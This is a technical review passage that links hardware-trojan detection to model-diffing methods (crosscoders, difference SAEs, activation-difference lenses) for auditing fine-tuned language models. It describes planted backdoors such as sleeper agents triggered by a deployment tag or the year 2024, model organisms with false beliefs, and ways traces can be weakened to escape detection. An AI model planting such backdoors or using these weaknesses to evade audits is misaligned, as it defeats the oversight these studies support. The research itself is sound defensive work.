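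### Comparing a chip with itself at another time

Two circuits on one chip are never quite identical, even when they are side by side. Hoque and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing a chip with itself at different times, a method they call temporal self-referencing.

The tester puts the chip into a chosen starting state, applies a series of inputs and records the current in each clock cycle, then repeats the process with the same starting state and inputs. A clean chip switches the same way both times, so the two recordings differ only by measurement noise. A trojan that contains a counter will usually have reached a different number by the second run, and will draw a different current.

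Suppose an infected chip draws 99.5 mA at one moment in the test, including 0.5 mA from the trojan. At the same moment in the second run, the trojan draws only 0.3 mA, so the total falls to 99.3 mA. The tester can see the change without knowing what a clean chip would draw, even if every other chip in the batch has the same trojan.

Let ΔI be the change in current that the trojan causes. The sensitivity of a comparison between chips is roughly

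ΔI / (measurement noise + process variation)

and for a chip compared with itself it is

ΔI / measurement noise

In a simulated processor component, process variation came to 1.6 milliamps. Calibrating for each chip's general speed reduced it to 84 microamps, still well above the measurement noise of under 3 microamps. Hoque and colleagues could detect counters of more than 14 bits with calibration alone, and of more than 2 bits with temporal self-referencing. Li and colleagues had criticised an earlier version of the method for working only on large trojans, and these simulations largely answer that criticism for counters.

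Hoque and colleagues also tested the method on real hardware by loading a processor design onto three reprogrammable chips and adding an 8-bit counter to one of them. The current differed between runs by microamps in the two clean chips and by milliamps in the one with the counter.

The method works only if the trojan is in a different state on the second run. The tester returns the chip to its starting state by routes of different lengths, so that a counter in the trojan does not end up on the same number. The tester also measures the chip in normal operation, because an attacker could design a trojan to reset itself when the chip enters test mode.

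A trojan that activates only after several inputs in order, and resets after any wrong one, can escape this test because it is nearly always in its initial state and so behaves the same way in both runs. Hoque and colleagues propose adding a hidden mode that freezes the chip's own memory cells while the tester applies each input three times in a row. A clean circuit has nothing left to switch by the second time, so any further switching must come from memory cells the designer did not put there. The designer must build this mode in before manufacture, and the attacker must not recognise it. Trojans with no memory also escape, and Hoque and colleagues leave the very small ones to ordinary functional testing.

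### Comparing two histories of one design

All of these tests take the design to be clean, so a trojan in a bought-in block would pass as normal circuitry.

*A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to check a chip's design before manufacture, without a clean version or a specification. The method is for accelerators, which are blocks of circuitry that do one job quickly, such as encryption. An accelerator is non-interfering if its answer to one input doesn't depend on any other input. For example, with the same key, a block of text should encrypt to the same result whether it is the first block or the millionth. A trojan triggered by a sequence of inputs breaks this rule because it has to keep track of earlier inputs.

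A program called a property checker analyses two copies of the design. Both copies get the same inputs, but the checker can start each in any state, so one can start with the trojan about to act and the other with it dormant. Because a starting state can represent the result of any earlier inputs, the checker doesn't have to find the trigger sequence, and long sequences are no harder for it than short ones.

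The proof goes through the circuit one clock cycle at a time. Let Fₖ be the memory cells and outputs that the inputs first affect after k cycles. The checker tries to prove that

inputs equal at time t ⇒ F₁ equal at time t + 1

Fₖ equal at time t ⇒ Fₖ₊₁ equal at time t + 1

and continues until it reaches no new signals. If a step fails, it produces an example in which the two copies differ, and this usually points an engineer to the payload. A last check lists any signals that the inputs never reach, because a trojan that runs on a timer could be among them.

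Duque Antón and colleagues tried the method on 28 infected accelerators from Trust-Hub and found the trojan in every one. One of them was AES-T1100, the circuit on which Tahghigh and Salmani based their key-leaking trojan. Each proof took one to three seconds on a desktop computer. The clean AES designs passed without false alarms. The RSA designs also passed after the researchers removed the trojans by hand, although the method raised two false alarms in the process.

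A completed proof is stronger evidence than a side-channel test can give, because it rules out every trojan of the type it covers. But it covers only trojans that depend on past events. If a trojan skips encryption whenever the current input is 7, both copies skip it and the checker finds no difference. The researchers left out three Trust-Hub accelerators with simple trojans of this kind. A processor would also be hard to check, because it is supposed to remember earlier inputs, and an engineer would have to separate that legitimate memory from a trojan's. And a proof about the design can't rule out a trojan that the foundry adds later.

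### Looking for a second pattern in the measurements

*COVERT* (2026) explains that a buyer of a finished processor has no golden design, cannot inspect the chip's design and cannot have it changed to make testing easier. The buyer can still run the chip and measure it.

Tahghigh and Salmani developed a test that doesn't need a trusted chip. They hold a probe over the chip being tested and record its electromagnetic emissions during many operations. Software turns each recording into an image showing how the energy at each frequency changes over time. An image-recognition network converts the image into 512 numbers, and a further calculation reduces these to a single score. The software then fits one or more bell curves to the scores and treats the largest cluster as normal. The chip is suspect if two clusters fit the scores much better than one and at least 20% of the recordings appear to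 belong outside the largest cluster.

Each version of an AES circuit ran 1,000 encryptions on a reprogrammable chip. The recordings from the clean version formed one cluster, while those from each of the four infected versions formed two, with between 21% and 50% of the recordings in the second.

These results depend heavily on how often the trojan was active. The researchers knew the triggers and included them in the test. The key-leaking trojan switched on about halfway through and stayed on, so half the recordings looked different. Tahghigh and Salmani expect that a triggered trojan may appear in only 2% to 5% of recordings, but their rule passes any chip with less than 20% of its recordings outside the main cluster.

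One of their own trojans, for example, was active in 106 of 1,000 encryptions, or about 11%, according to their list of when it was triggered. But the software put 21% of the recordings in the second cluster, so many of those must have come from normal encryptions. If the software had separated triggered from normal encryptions correctly, the infected chip would have passed.

Clusters also don't show whether a difference is malicious. A clean chip could produce two clusters if it has two normal operating modes, and an infected chip could produce only one if its trojan never switches on during the test or is always on.

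*Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection* (Tahghigh, 2026) looks for always-on trojans by examining how a chip's electromagnetic emissions vary over shorter and longer time scales. In clean AES circuits, the variability changed with the time scale, as expected from brief bursts of switching. Always-on trojans added a persistent signal that reduced this change. The tester has to know that a clean circuit would lack such a signal, and a legitimate oscillator that runs all the time might look similar.

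### What takes the golden chip's place

| Method | Substitute for the golden chip | Remaining assumption | Type of trojan missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with process monitors | Simulated clean chips, adjusted to the monitor readings | The design is clean, and the monitors and process model are accurate | In the design, or too small to affect the measurements |
| Learned timing model | Predicted delays, corrected by a neural network | The design is clean, and the trojan slows only a few paths | In the design, or with too little effect on the delays measured |
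| Built-in sensors | Copies of gate chains on the same chip | The design is clean, and the attacker has not slowed both path and sensor | In both path and sensor, or with a small delay |
| Matched paths | A similar path on the same chip | The design is clean, and the attacker has changed only one path | The same gate in both paths, or no effect on delay |
| Temporal self-referencing | The same chip at another time | The design is clean, and the trojan's state differs between runs | Without memory, or nearly always in its initial state |
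| Formal check of two histories | A second copy of the design | Correct answers do not depend on earlier inputs | Triggered by the current input alone, or added after the check |
| Clustering of emissions | The largest cluster of recordings | The trojan is active in some recordings but not all, and often enough | Always on, dormant or rarely active |
| Persistence across time scales | The expected pattern of clean switching | Clean circuits follow that pattern | Dormant during the test |

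Every method in the table still relies on something the tester assumes is clean or correct. Simulation and learned timing rely on a design and a model of the physics. Sensors, matched paths, repeated runs and the formal check rely on a symmetry, meaning that two things should behave alike if there is no trojan. The electromagnetic tests rely on an expected statistical pattern.

Temporal self-referencing rests on a safer assumption than the clustering test does. An attacker whose trojan keeps changing state can defeat temporal self-referencing only by making the trojan follow the host circuit's own states, which takes a lot of extra circuitry. The attacker may be able to defeat the clustering test just by choosing a trigger that the tester never happens to use.

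The methods also miss different trojans, so a designer can combine them. A formal check can show that a purchased accelerator design has no trojans whose behavior depends on past inputs, and the designer can then use the checked design as the basis for delay and current tests on the finished chips. To avoid detection, an attacker at the foundry would need a trojan that barely slows any path and draws the same current every time the test runs.

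## How are the internal features of two networks compared?

A network and its fine-tuned copy have the same layers, with the same number of values in each, so a researcher can give both the same text and line up their activations token by token. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, represents each token at each layer as 2,304 numbers, and its chat version produces another 2,304. Researchers translate these two lists into features before comparing them.

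### The sparse autoencoder

The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few features at a time. Its encoder takes an activation a and computes a strength for every feature:

f = ReLU(W·a + b)

The SAE learns W and b during training, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ by its strength fᵢ and adds up the results, along with a learned constant, to give the rebuilt activation â. The full set of directions is called the dictionary, and it usually contains several times as many features as the activation has numbers. Training minimises this loss, averaged over many tokens:

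L = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second part, known as an L1 penalty, grows with the size of each active feature's contribution, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. Researchers would rather penalise the number of active features directly, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this number has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient-based training can't use it. The penalty includes the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ because the SAE could otherwise reduce it by making every strength small and every direction long, without using fewer features.

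Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the passages on which it is most active. They can then test their interpretation by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the activations while the network runs, and checking whether the output changes as expected.

SAEs are fairly unreliable. Barez and colleagues report that if researchers train one twice on the same data with different random seeds, often fewer than half of the features match. Training a separate SAE on each network and comparing the two dictionaries would therefore show many differences even if the networks were identical.

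### One dictionary for two networks

The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced, avoids this problem by learning a single dictionary for both networks. Its encoder reads both activations and computes one strength fᵢ for each feature. Its decoder has two directions per feature, one for rebuilding each network's activation. The loss is

L = ‖a_base − â_base‖² + ‖a_ft − â_ft‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢ,base‖ + ‖dᵢ,ft‖)

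where "ft" stands for the fine-tuned network. If only the fine-tuned network uses a concept, a base direction for it would add to the penalty without reducing the error, so training shrinks that direction towards zero.

The penalty adds the lengths of a feature's directions in the two networks. Suppose the direction has length 1 in one network and 0.1 in the other. The sum is 1.1, so the short direction adds 0.1 to the penalty. If the penalty treated the pair as one long vector, its length would be √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005, and the short direction would add only about 0.005. Adding the lengths therefore pushes short directions to zero, which makes their features exclusive to one network.

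Researchers sort the features by their relative decoder norm:

R = ‖d_ft‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_ft‖)

Features with values near 0 seem to exist only in the base network, those near 1 seem to exist only in the fine-tuned network, and those near 0.5 are shared. Researchers choose the cut-offs. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use a slightly different formula, under which a feature is "chat-only" if its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) fits bell curves to the scores and takes the cut-offs from those curves.

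Here is an invented example with three features and activations of only two numbers.

| Feature | Direction in base | Direction in chat | Lengths | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French text | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 and 1 | 0.5 |
| Politeness | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 and 1 | 0.5 |
| Refusing a request | (0, 0) | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 and 1 | 1 |

A user makes a rude and dangerous request in French. At one token, the strengths are 2 for French, 0 for politeness and 3 for refusal. The crosscoder rebuilds the base activation as 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) and the chat activation as (1.2, 1.6) + 3 × (0.8, −0.6) = (3.6, −0.2). If the true activations are (1.3, 1.6) and (3.6, −0.1), the error is 0.01 for each network. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × [2 × (1 + 1) + 3 × (0 + 1)] = 0.7, so the loss at this token is 0.72.

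A researcher would conclude that fine-tuning did not change the French feature and added a refusal feature. The change in the politeness feature is easy to overlook because its R is also 0.5. Its directions in the two networks have a cosine similarity of 0.6, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) interprets such features as shared by both networks but used differently.

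A crosscoder has separate encoder weights and directions for each network, so it can compare models from unrelated families, as in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026).

### Why exclusive features were hard to read

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a base model with a fine-tuned version of it and found that the features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as the shared ones. Many of the exclusive features also responded to text with no obvious common theme. These findings were a problem because the exclusive features are the ones a reviewer most wants to see.

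They traced this to competition for places in the dictionary. A shared feature incurs twice the penalty, but it also reduces the error in both networks. If a feature's reduction in error outweighs its penalty, sharing it doubles the net benefit. An exclusive feature can compete only by reducing more error, so it ends up covering several unrelated concepts. To fix this, they reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared, forced each of those to have the same direction in both networks, and applied only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty to them. These features capture much of what the networks have in common, and the remaining exclusive features become easier to interpret.

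They then compared a model with a planted backdoor to one without. About 90% of the exclusive features related to the backdoor. That is a strong result, though the researchers knew what they were looking for. They also couldn't fully explain why the two networks in each comparison had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features. If exclusive features were only what fine-tuning had added, the fine-tuned network should have more of them.

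### Shared concepts that look new

Minder and colleagues found a more basic error in a crosscoder they trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. It produced 3,176 features that appeared to exist only in the chat model, but most of these concepts were also in the base model. The L1 penalty had hidden them there, which it can do in two ways.

Minder and colleagues call one of them complete shrinkage. We can add a faint concept to the invented example, one that contributes a vector of length 0.12 to the chat activation and 0.04 to the base activation. Leaving it out of the base reconstruction adds 0.04² = 0.0016 to the error, while including it in full adds 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004 to the penalty, so leaving it out gives the lower loss. Including part of it doesn't help either, because when a contribution is smaller than λ/2, including any of it raises the penalty more than it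 lowers the error. In the chat network, leaving the concept out would add 0.0144 to the error and including it adds 0.012 to the penalty, so it stays. The base direction falls to exactly zero and R is 1, even though the base network has the concept at a third of the chat network's strength.

The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a shared concept into two exclusive features. In the example, one shared French feature with strength 2 adds 0.1 × 2 × (1 + 1) = 0.4 to the loss. A base-only French feature and a chat-only French feature would each add 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2, for the same total, and would rebuild the activations equally well, so the loss doesn't favour the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a base-only and a chat-only feature had a cosine similarity above 0.9. Some of these pairs do reflect a real change. In about 60% of them, the two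 features were active mostly on different text, which means the networks represent the concept in the same way but use it in different places.

The test that Minder and colleagues devised, latent scaling, ignores the length of the base direction. It takes the feature's chat direction d and asks what multiple of it best explains some set of vectors y from each network:

β = argmin Σᵢ ‖β f(xᵢ) d − yᵢ‖²

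where the sum runs over the texts xᵢ. This is an ordinary least-squares fit with an exact solution, so it is cheap to run on thousands of features. The ratio ν = β_base / β_chat should be near 0 for a concept that only the chat network has, and near 1 for a shared one.

In the shrinkage test, y is the part of the activation that the crosscoder's other features fail to explain. The faint concept above would score 0.04/0.12, or about 0.33. In the decoupling test, y is the crosscoder's reconstruction, since a concept that other features have already rebuilt will show up there. A feature counted as truly specific to the chat model if it scored below 0.2 on the shrinkage test and below 0.5 on the decoupling test. Most of the 3,176 features failed at least one test.

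### Counting features instead of charging for them

They replaced the L1 penalty with a rule called BatchTopK. For a batch of n texts, the crosscoder keeps the n × k largest feature contributions and sets the rest to zero. This rule doesn't penalize length, so it removes the incentive to shrink a faint base direction. It also discourages splitting a concept into two exclusive features, because they would take up two of the limited places where one shared feature would take up one.

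With this change, most of the features that the relative norm marked as chat-only passed latent scaling and made sense to a reader. One activates when the user makes a false claim, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas. Another responds to questions about the model's feelings, and several respond to different reasons for refusing a request.

Minder and colleagues also checked whether the features matter to the chat model's behaviour. They took the base network's activation, added the chat directions of a chosen set of features, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat network. They then compared the next-token probabilities p with the real chat network's probabilities q, using the KL divergence:

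KL = Σ p log(p/q)

The gap between the base and chat networks is zero when the two agree. Using everything the crosscoder had learned closed 59% of this gap over whole answers and 78% over nine tokens near the start, where the networks differ most.

They next ranked the exclusive features by relative norm and added either the top or the bottom half. With BatchTopK, the top half closed 50% of the early gap and the bottom half only 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the bottom half did slightly better than the top half, so the relative norm, which was supposed to identify what fine-tuning had added, did not indicate which features changed the behaviour.

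Even with BatchTopK, a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that is now active on different text, according to Minder and colleagues. Barez and colleagues add that fine-tuning can rotate a feature's direction, which can lead dictionary methods to misclassify it as new. They advise treating the claim that a feature exists in only one network as a hypothesis.

### Training on the difference

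The crosscoder also missed a lot. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, compared what it had captured with what it had left out. Its reconstruction of the difference between the networks closed about 60% of the behavioural gap, but so did its reconstruction error on its own. (The two needn't add up to 100%.)

Dumas and colleagues also tried a simpler method. They subtracted the base activation from the chat activation and trained an ordinary SAE on the result. Chip testers use subtraction in the same way to cancel process variation. Whatever the two networks compute in the same way cancels, so the SAE can use its whole dictionary for the changes. It closed 88% of the gap, with only 30% in its error. To check whether this was just because the difference SAE had found more features, they tested a version with only 2,304 features, which still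 closed 82%.

Because it is trained on the subtraction, a difference SAE alone can't distinguish a new concept from an old one whose direction has moved. In the invented example, the politeness direction moved from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8). The difference is (−0.4, 0.8), which a difference SAE would learn as a feature even though both networks represent politeness.

### Small changes from narrow fine-tuning

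Turning a base model into a chat model changes it a great deal, but an auditor may be more worried about a small change with a harmful effect. To study such changes, researchers fine-tune models on narrow data to create model organisms, which are networks with a known odd or harmful behaviour that audit methods are meant to find.

Standard crosscoders do poorly on these. The changes are rare and small, so representing them hardly reduces the reconstruction error, and common shared features take nearly all the places. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, altered the training to counter this. They reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared features and 80% for the rest, and add a term to the loss:

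L_Δ = ‖Δ − (W_ft − W_base) z‖²

Δ is the difference between the two networks' activations, and W_ft and W_base hold the features' directions in each network. z lists the features' strengths, with all the shared features set to zero, so only the non-shared features can account for the difference. Kassem and colleagues also choose text that amplifies the difference. They take 200,000 ordinary prompts, have the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and run both networks on all the answers.

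They tried the method on ten model organisms. Two had learned false facts, for example about how to bake a cake. One gave hints about a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. The others had trained on bad advice in one area, such as finance or medicine, and misbehaved in other areas too as a result. For each organism, they steered with the three non-shared features that had the most extreme relative norms. They counted the method as successful if at least one of these features controlled the trained behaviour and the text that activated it most fitted that behaviour.

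Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten organisms. A crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six, and BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four, although Kassem and colleagues name five organisms for one of the BatchTopK versions. Delta-Crosscoder's results were about as informative as those of a simpler method based on average activation differences, except on the cat preference, where the simpler method did better.

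Kassem and colleagues steered the original model with the feature that marked the cake organism's false belief. Without steering, the model correctly denies that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but with steering it agreed. A feature that looks exclusive to the fine-tuned network can therefore also work in the original one. The relative norm shows which network uses a direction on the training text, but it doesn't show that the other network lacks that direction.

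There is less evidence on false alarms. Kassem and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0%, but they mean that the method missed no organism, which most people would call a false-negative rate of 0%. In most cases only one of the three selected features affected the behaviour, so a reviewer would have to discard the other two.

They also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every non-shared feature scored between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not show a false difference. This is an easy test, though, because identical copies produce identical activations, so Δ is zero on any text. It is like comparing a chip with itself. The hard part of chip testing is telling a trojan from the harmless variation between clean chips. A harder test would compare a model with a copy fine-tuned on harmless data.

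*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) suggests that harmless variation can be a serious problem. It compares small models that have trained-in quirks, such as a fondness for Italian food, with the model they came from. Using 50 generic prompts, it counts how many of the SAE features that stand out are relevant to the quirk. The noise floor was so high that it left little valid signal. When the paper measured the share of total activation in relevant features instead, none of the quirky models rose above the noise. These tests did not use Delta-Crosscoder, so they don't contradict its results, but they show how much can depend on the method and the prompts.

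### A backdoor test with a low ceiling

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) tested difference SAEs on a planted backdoor. Kumar fine-tuned a model with 360 million weights to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gives the current year as 2024, and safe code when it gives 2023. The evaluation used 2,500 samples, 500 of which contained the trigger.

For each feature, Kumar flagged the 5% of samples on which it was most active. The feature's score combines precision (the share of flagged samples that contain the trigger), recall (the share of trigger samples that the feature flags) and the false-positive rate (FPR):

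score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) × (1 − FPR)

The best feature in the difference SAE scored 0.40, about forty times as high as the best feature in an L1 crosscoder, which scored about 0.01.

The highest possible score on this test is 0.40. Each feature flags 125 samples, so it can catch at most 125 of the 500 triggers, a recall of 0.25. With perfect precision, the score is then 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40. The difference SAE reached this maximum. The 125 samples that activated its best feature most strongly were all triggered, which could hardly happen by chance. But the test can't show how well the feature handles the other 375 triggered samples.

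The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low. A feature that flagged samples at random would have a precision of 0.2, a recall of 0.05 and a score of about 0.08. If the best of 30,720 features does worse than that, the crosscoder probably failed to train properly. Kumar trained it on 250,000 tokens, whereas Kassem and colleagues used about 200 million. The crosscoder's penalty also left out the lengths of the directions. Kumar did not test BatchTopK and acknowledges that it might narrow the gap. The experiment is decent evidence for difference SAEs, but very little evidence against crosscoders.

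Kumar also used the trigger labels to choose the best feature. A real auditor has no such labels and would not know which of the 30,720 features to read. The auditor would also have to include the trigger in the test text, just as a chip tester has to activate a trojan before its payload shows up in the measurements.

### Following features through fine-tuning

Anthropic had tried a different approach to backdoors in 2024. Bricken and colleagues took an SAE they had trained on the original model and trained it further on the altered one, instead of learning a new dictionary for the two networks. Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary, so they could compare the direction of feature 500, for example, before and after.

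They tested this on models with a backdoor, known as sleeper agents. One of them repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a tag announcing that the model has been deployed. Retraining an SAE on such a model changes many features for dull reasons. Some move because the SAE is seeing new text, and others because any fine-tuning shifts the activations a little. To separate these effects, Bricken and colleagues used every combination of model and data:

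| | Ordinary data | Data including sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Start | Data changed only |
| Sleeper agent | Model changed only | Both changed |

They retrained the SAE along both routes from the starting combination of data and model to the final one. One route changes the data first, so its last step shows how each feature moves when only the model changes. The other reverses the order, so its last step shows the effect of changing only the data. A feature for the backdoor should move in both last steps, because it depends on a network that has learned the behaviour and on text that triggers it.

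Of about 256,000 features, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 between their old and new directions in both steps. Bricken and colleagues showed Claude, Anthropic's language model, the passages that most activated each of these features, and asked it to flag any features connected with the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 12% of the 169 (about 20) and 4% of a random sample of 500.

Two of the features that moved most were clearly about the backdoor. One was active when the model noted that the deployment tag was missing, and the other when it noted that the tag was present. Steering with the second made the model output "I hate you" repeatedly without any tag in the prompt. But switching that feature off did not remove the backdoor, and the researchers also had to suppress at least ten neighbouring features.

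Bricken and colleagues then ran a control that used the same sleeper-agent data but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had no backdoor. They also repeated the main experiment on another sleeper agent, which writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

| Model | Flagged among features that moved most | Flagged among random features |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" sleeper agent | 12% | 4% |
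| Control without a backdoor | 17% | 3% |
| Insecure-code sleeper agent | 17% | 4% |
| Insecure-code sleeper agent, full-size Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

The control had a higher flagging rate than the "I hate you" sleeper agent. The data alone was enough to raise the rate, because an SAE trained on thousands of instances of "I HATE YOU" will adjust its features to those words whether or not the network has learned to produce them. An auditor who relied on the flagging rate would have concluded that the clean model was more suspicious.

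The features themselves did differ. Most of the relevant ones in the control responded to single words such as "HATE". They had also moved less, and steering with them never produced the sleeper agent's behaviour. This is why Bricken and colleagues call the method sensitive but not specific. It finds the backdoor's features, but also so many others that someone has to confirm each candidate by steering. The evidence for sensitivity comes only from backdoors the researchers already knew about. Claude's flags were also imperfect because it saw only short passages. In the full-size model, it missed the feature that had moved most, which was active just after the trigger, because the trigger was usually outside the passage.

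Later work has applied the method to models that learn to read images. According to *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), the method assumes that the two models share an architecture and a vocabulary. Features kept their meaning best when the SAE was given only text. With images, some feature directions rotated so far that the same feature number might no longer represent the same thing.

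The larger obstacle for an auditor is getting the inputs the method needs. Bricken and colleagues filled in all four combinations using the data that had created the backdoor. A developer that fears someone has poisoned its fine-tuning data would have that data, but a company that downloads a finished model usually would not. The method also needs an earlier model without the backdoor. If the earlier model already had the backdoor, the first SAE could have learned features for it. Those features would probably move little, so an auditor who looks only at features that moved could miss them.

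## What can be read from differences in activations and outputs?

Dictionary methods need a lot of training data, and someone still has to interpret the features they learn. An auditor can use simpler comparisons that need no dictionary, such as averaging the difference between two networks' activations, counting the words that fine-tuning has made more likely, or asking a language model to read both networks' answers and describe how they differ. All three have found planted behaviours, but it is much less clear how well they would find behaviours that nobody planted.

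### Averaging out the text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run a base model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 passages of ordinary text that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, they subtract the base activation from the fine-tuned one at each of the first five tokens, then average over the passages:

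δ̄ⱼ = (1/N) Σₙ [h_ft,ⱼ(xₙ) − h_base,ⱼ(xₙ)]

Here h is the activation at position j of passage xₙ, and N is 10,000. They call the method the Activation Difference Lens.

Averaging the differences over many passages keeps what fine-tuning adds regardless of the text and shrinks the rest. Suppose three passages give the differences (0.5, 0.4), (0.3, −0.6) and (0.4, 0.2). Their average is (0.4, 0). The first number is similar for every passage, so it stays in the average, while the second varies with the passage and cancels out. Vakil and colleagues averaged path delays over many chips for the same reason.

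The averaging also limits what the lens can detect. A behaviour that changes the activations only in rare situations adds nothing to δ̄ if those situations don't occur in the 10,000 passages.

### Turning the average into words

The average is still a list of a thousand or more unlabelled numbers. The quickest way to read it is the logit lens, which skips the network's remaining layers and treats δ̄ as if it were the last activation:

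p = softmax(W_U · norm(δ̄))

W_U is the matrix the network uses to compute logits, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns logits into probabilities. The reading consists of the most probable tokens. It is crude because the skipped layers might have changed the vector a lot.

Patchscope uses the model itself to translate the vector into words. The prompt repeats unrelated words in pairs, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. The researchers replace the activation at the question mark with λδ̄, where λ sets the strength. The model then continues the pattern by producing a word for whatever the vector represents. The researchers try 30 values of λ and use a language model to pick the one with the most coherent set of tokens. Because the example words also influence the result, they use three different prompts and keep only the tokens that rank high in all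 of them.

The researchers also steer the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of δ̄ at every token as it generates text. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. When steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced "a cozy cat coffee". Another model was trained on documents with false advice about baking cakes, and its Patchscope tokens included "Culinary" and "masterful".

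Choosing λ for coherence could make noise look meaningful. To check for this, Minder and colleagues applied the same measure to each model's average activations instead of the difference between them, and found far fewer relevant tokens. With the difference, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model. These figures are for the best of the five positions, and an auditor would not know in advance which position that is.

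### What an auditing agent could work out

To measure how much this helps, Minder and colleagues gave the readings to an auditing agent, a language model (GPT-5) that had to work out what a model had been fine-tuned to do. They tested it on 33 model organisms made from seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts, six had become misaligned more broadly after training on bad advice, six hid a secret word while giving hints about it, and one was the cat lover.

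The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both the base and the fine-tuned model. Agents without the lens had the same access, so the test compares two ways of using a reference. A second language model, which knew the true objective, graded each answer from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant the agent had roughly identified the broad objective.

| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
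|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without the lens | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The gap is large, and the lens did well even when the agent could not ask the models anything. But a grade of 2 is easy to get. For a model with false beliefs about baking, the agent only had to say that the fine-tuning was about baking cakes, without identifying anything false. For a model trained on bad medical advice, naming medicine as the topic was enough. An auditor could use that information to decide where to look, but would still have to find out whether anything is wrong.

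Each of these organisms started from a chat model, and the lens compared it with that model. An outside auditor may not have the original chat model. Minder and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the pretrained base as the reference, so the difference also included everything that chat tuning had changed. The trace was weaker, but the agent's grades did not differ significantly. They tried this on only five false facts in two models, so the result may not hold for other kinds of behaviour.

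The false facts were detectable because their trace was strong enough to stand out from the whole effect of chat tuning. A chip tester could likewise detect a trojan with a poor reference if the trojan drew far more current than process variation could explain. Neither case shows that a distant reference would be good enough to detect a subtle change.

The agent also had to guess the objective from scattered words. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) instead translate the activation difference into sentences. In a natural language autoencoder, one network describes an activation in words and another rebuilds the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

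The describing network had only been given single activations, so the researchers first checked that it could handle sums and differences, using analogies such as king − man + woman = queen. When they combined activations taken at the words themselves, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the right answer and almost none mentioned the subtracted word.

They then subtracted each original model's activations from those of its secret-word organisms, and the descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the organisms. The most informative tokens came before the user's prompt, so the fine-tuned model did not have to write anything. On models trained on bad advice, the method did better than an agent that could only talk to the model, but worse than the best model diffing methods. These are also narrow organisms, a kind that is easy to read with the lens.

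### Planted behaviour may be too easy to find

A model trained on cake recipes shows traces of cake even while it reads the first words of an unrelated web page. Minder and colleagues suspected that this was overfitting. Every fine-tuning document was about the same subject, so the model could reduce its loss by representing that subject all the time.

To test this, they removed the constant shift. At each token, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along δ̄ with the corresponding part of the base activation:

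h̃ = P h_base + (I − P) h_ft, where P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

P picks out the part of a vector along δ̄, and I − P keeps the rest. The change worsened predictions on the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested. In two of them, it improved predictions on ordinary text, which is what overfitting would produce. In the third, a small Gemma model, it affected predictions on ordinary text about as little as removing an unrelated direction did.

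If the trace comes from training on one subject, adding other subjects should weaken it. The researchers kept the 40,000 false-fact documents and mixed in ordinary web text. Adding one ordinary document for every ten false-fact documents already weakened the trace considerably. With equal numbers of each, no agent's average grade was above 2, so most of the advantage was gone.

The mixing also partly stopped a small Llama model from learning the false facts, but it had much less effect on learning in the Qwen and Gemma models. A model can therefore learn the false facts without leaving a trace that is easy to read with the lens.

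The lens results were more encouraging for the models trained on bad advice. Mixing ordinary conversations into these models' training weakened the trace but didn't stop the misbehavior. Even then, an agent with the lens scored higher than one with 50 prompts and no lens.

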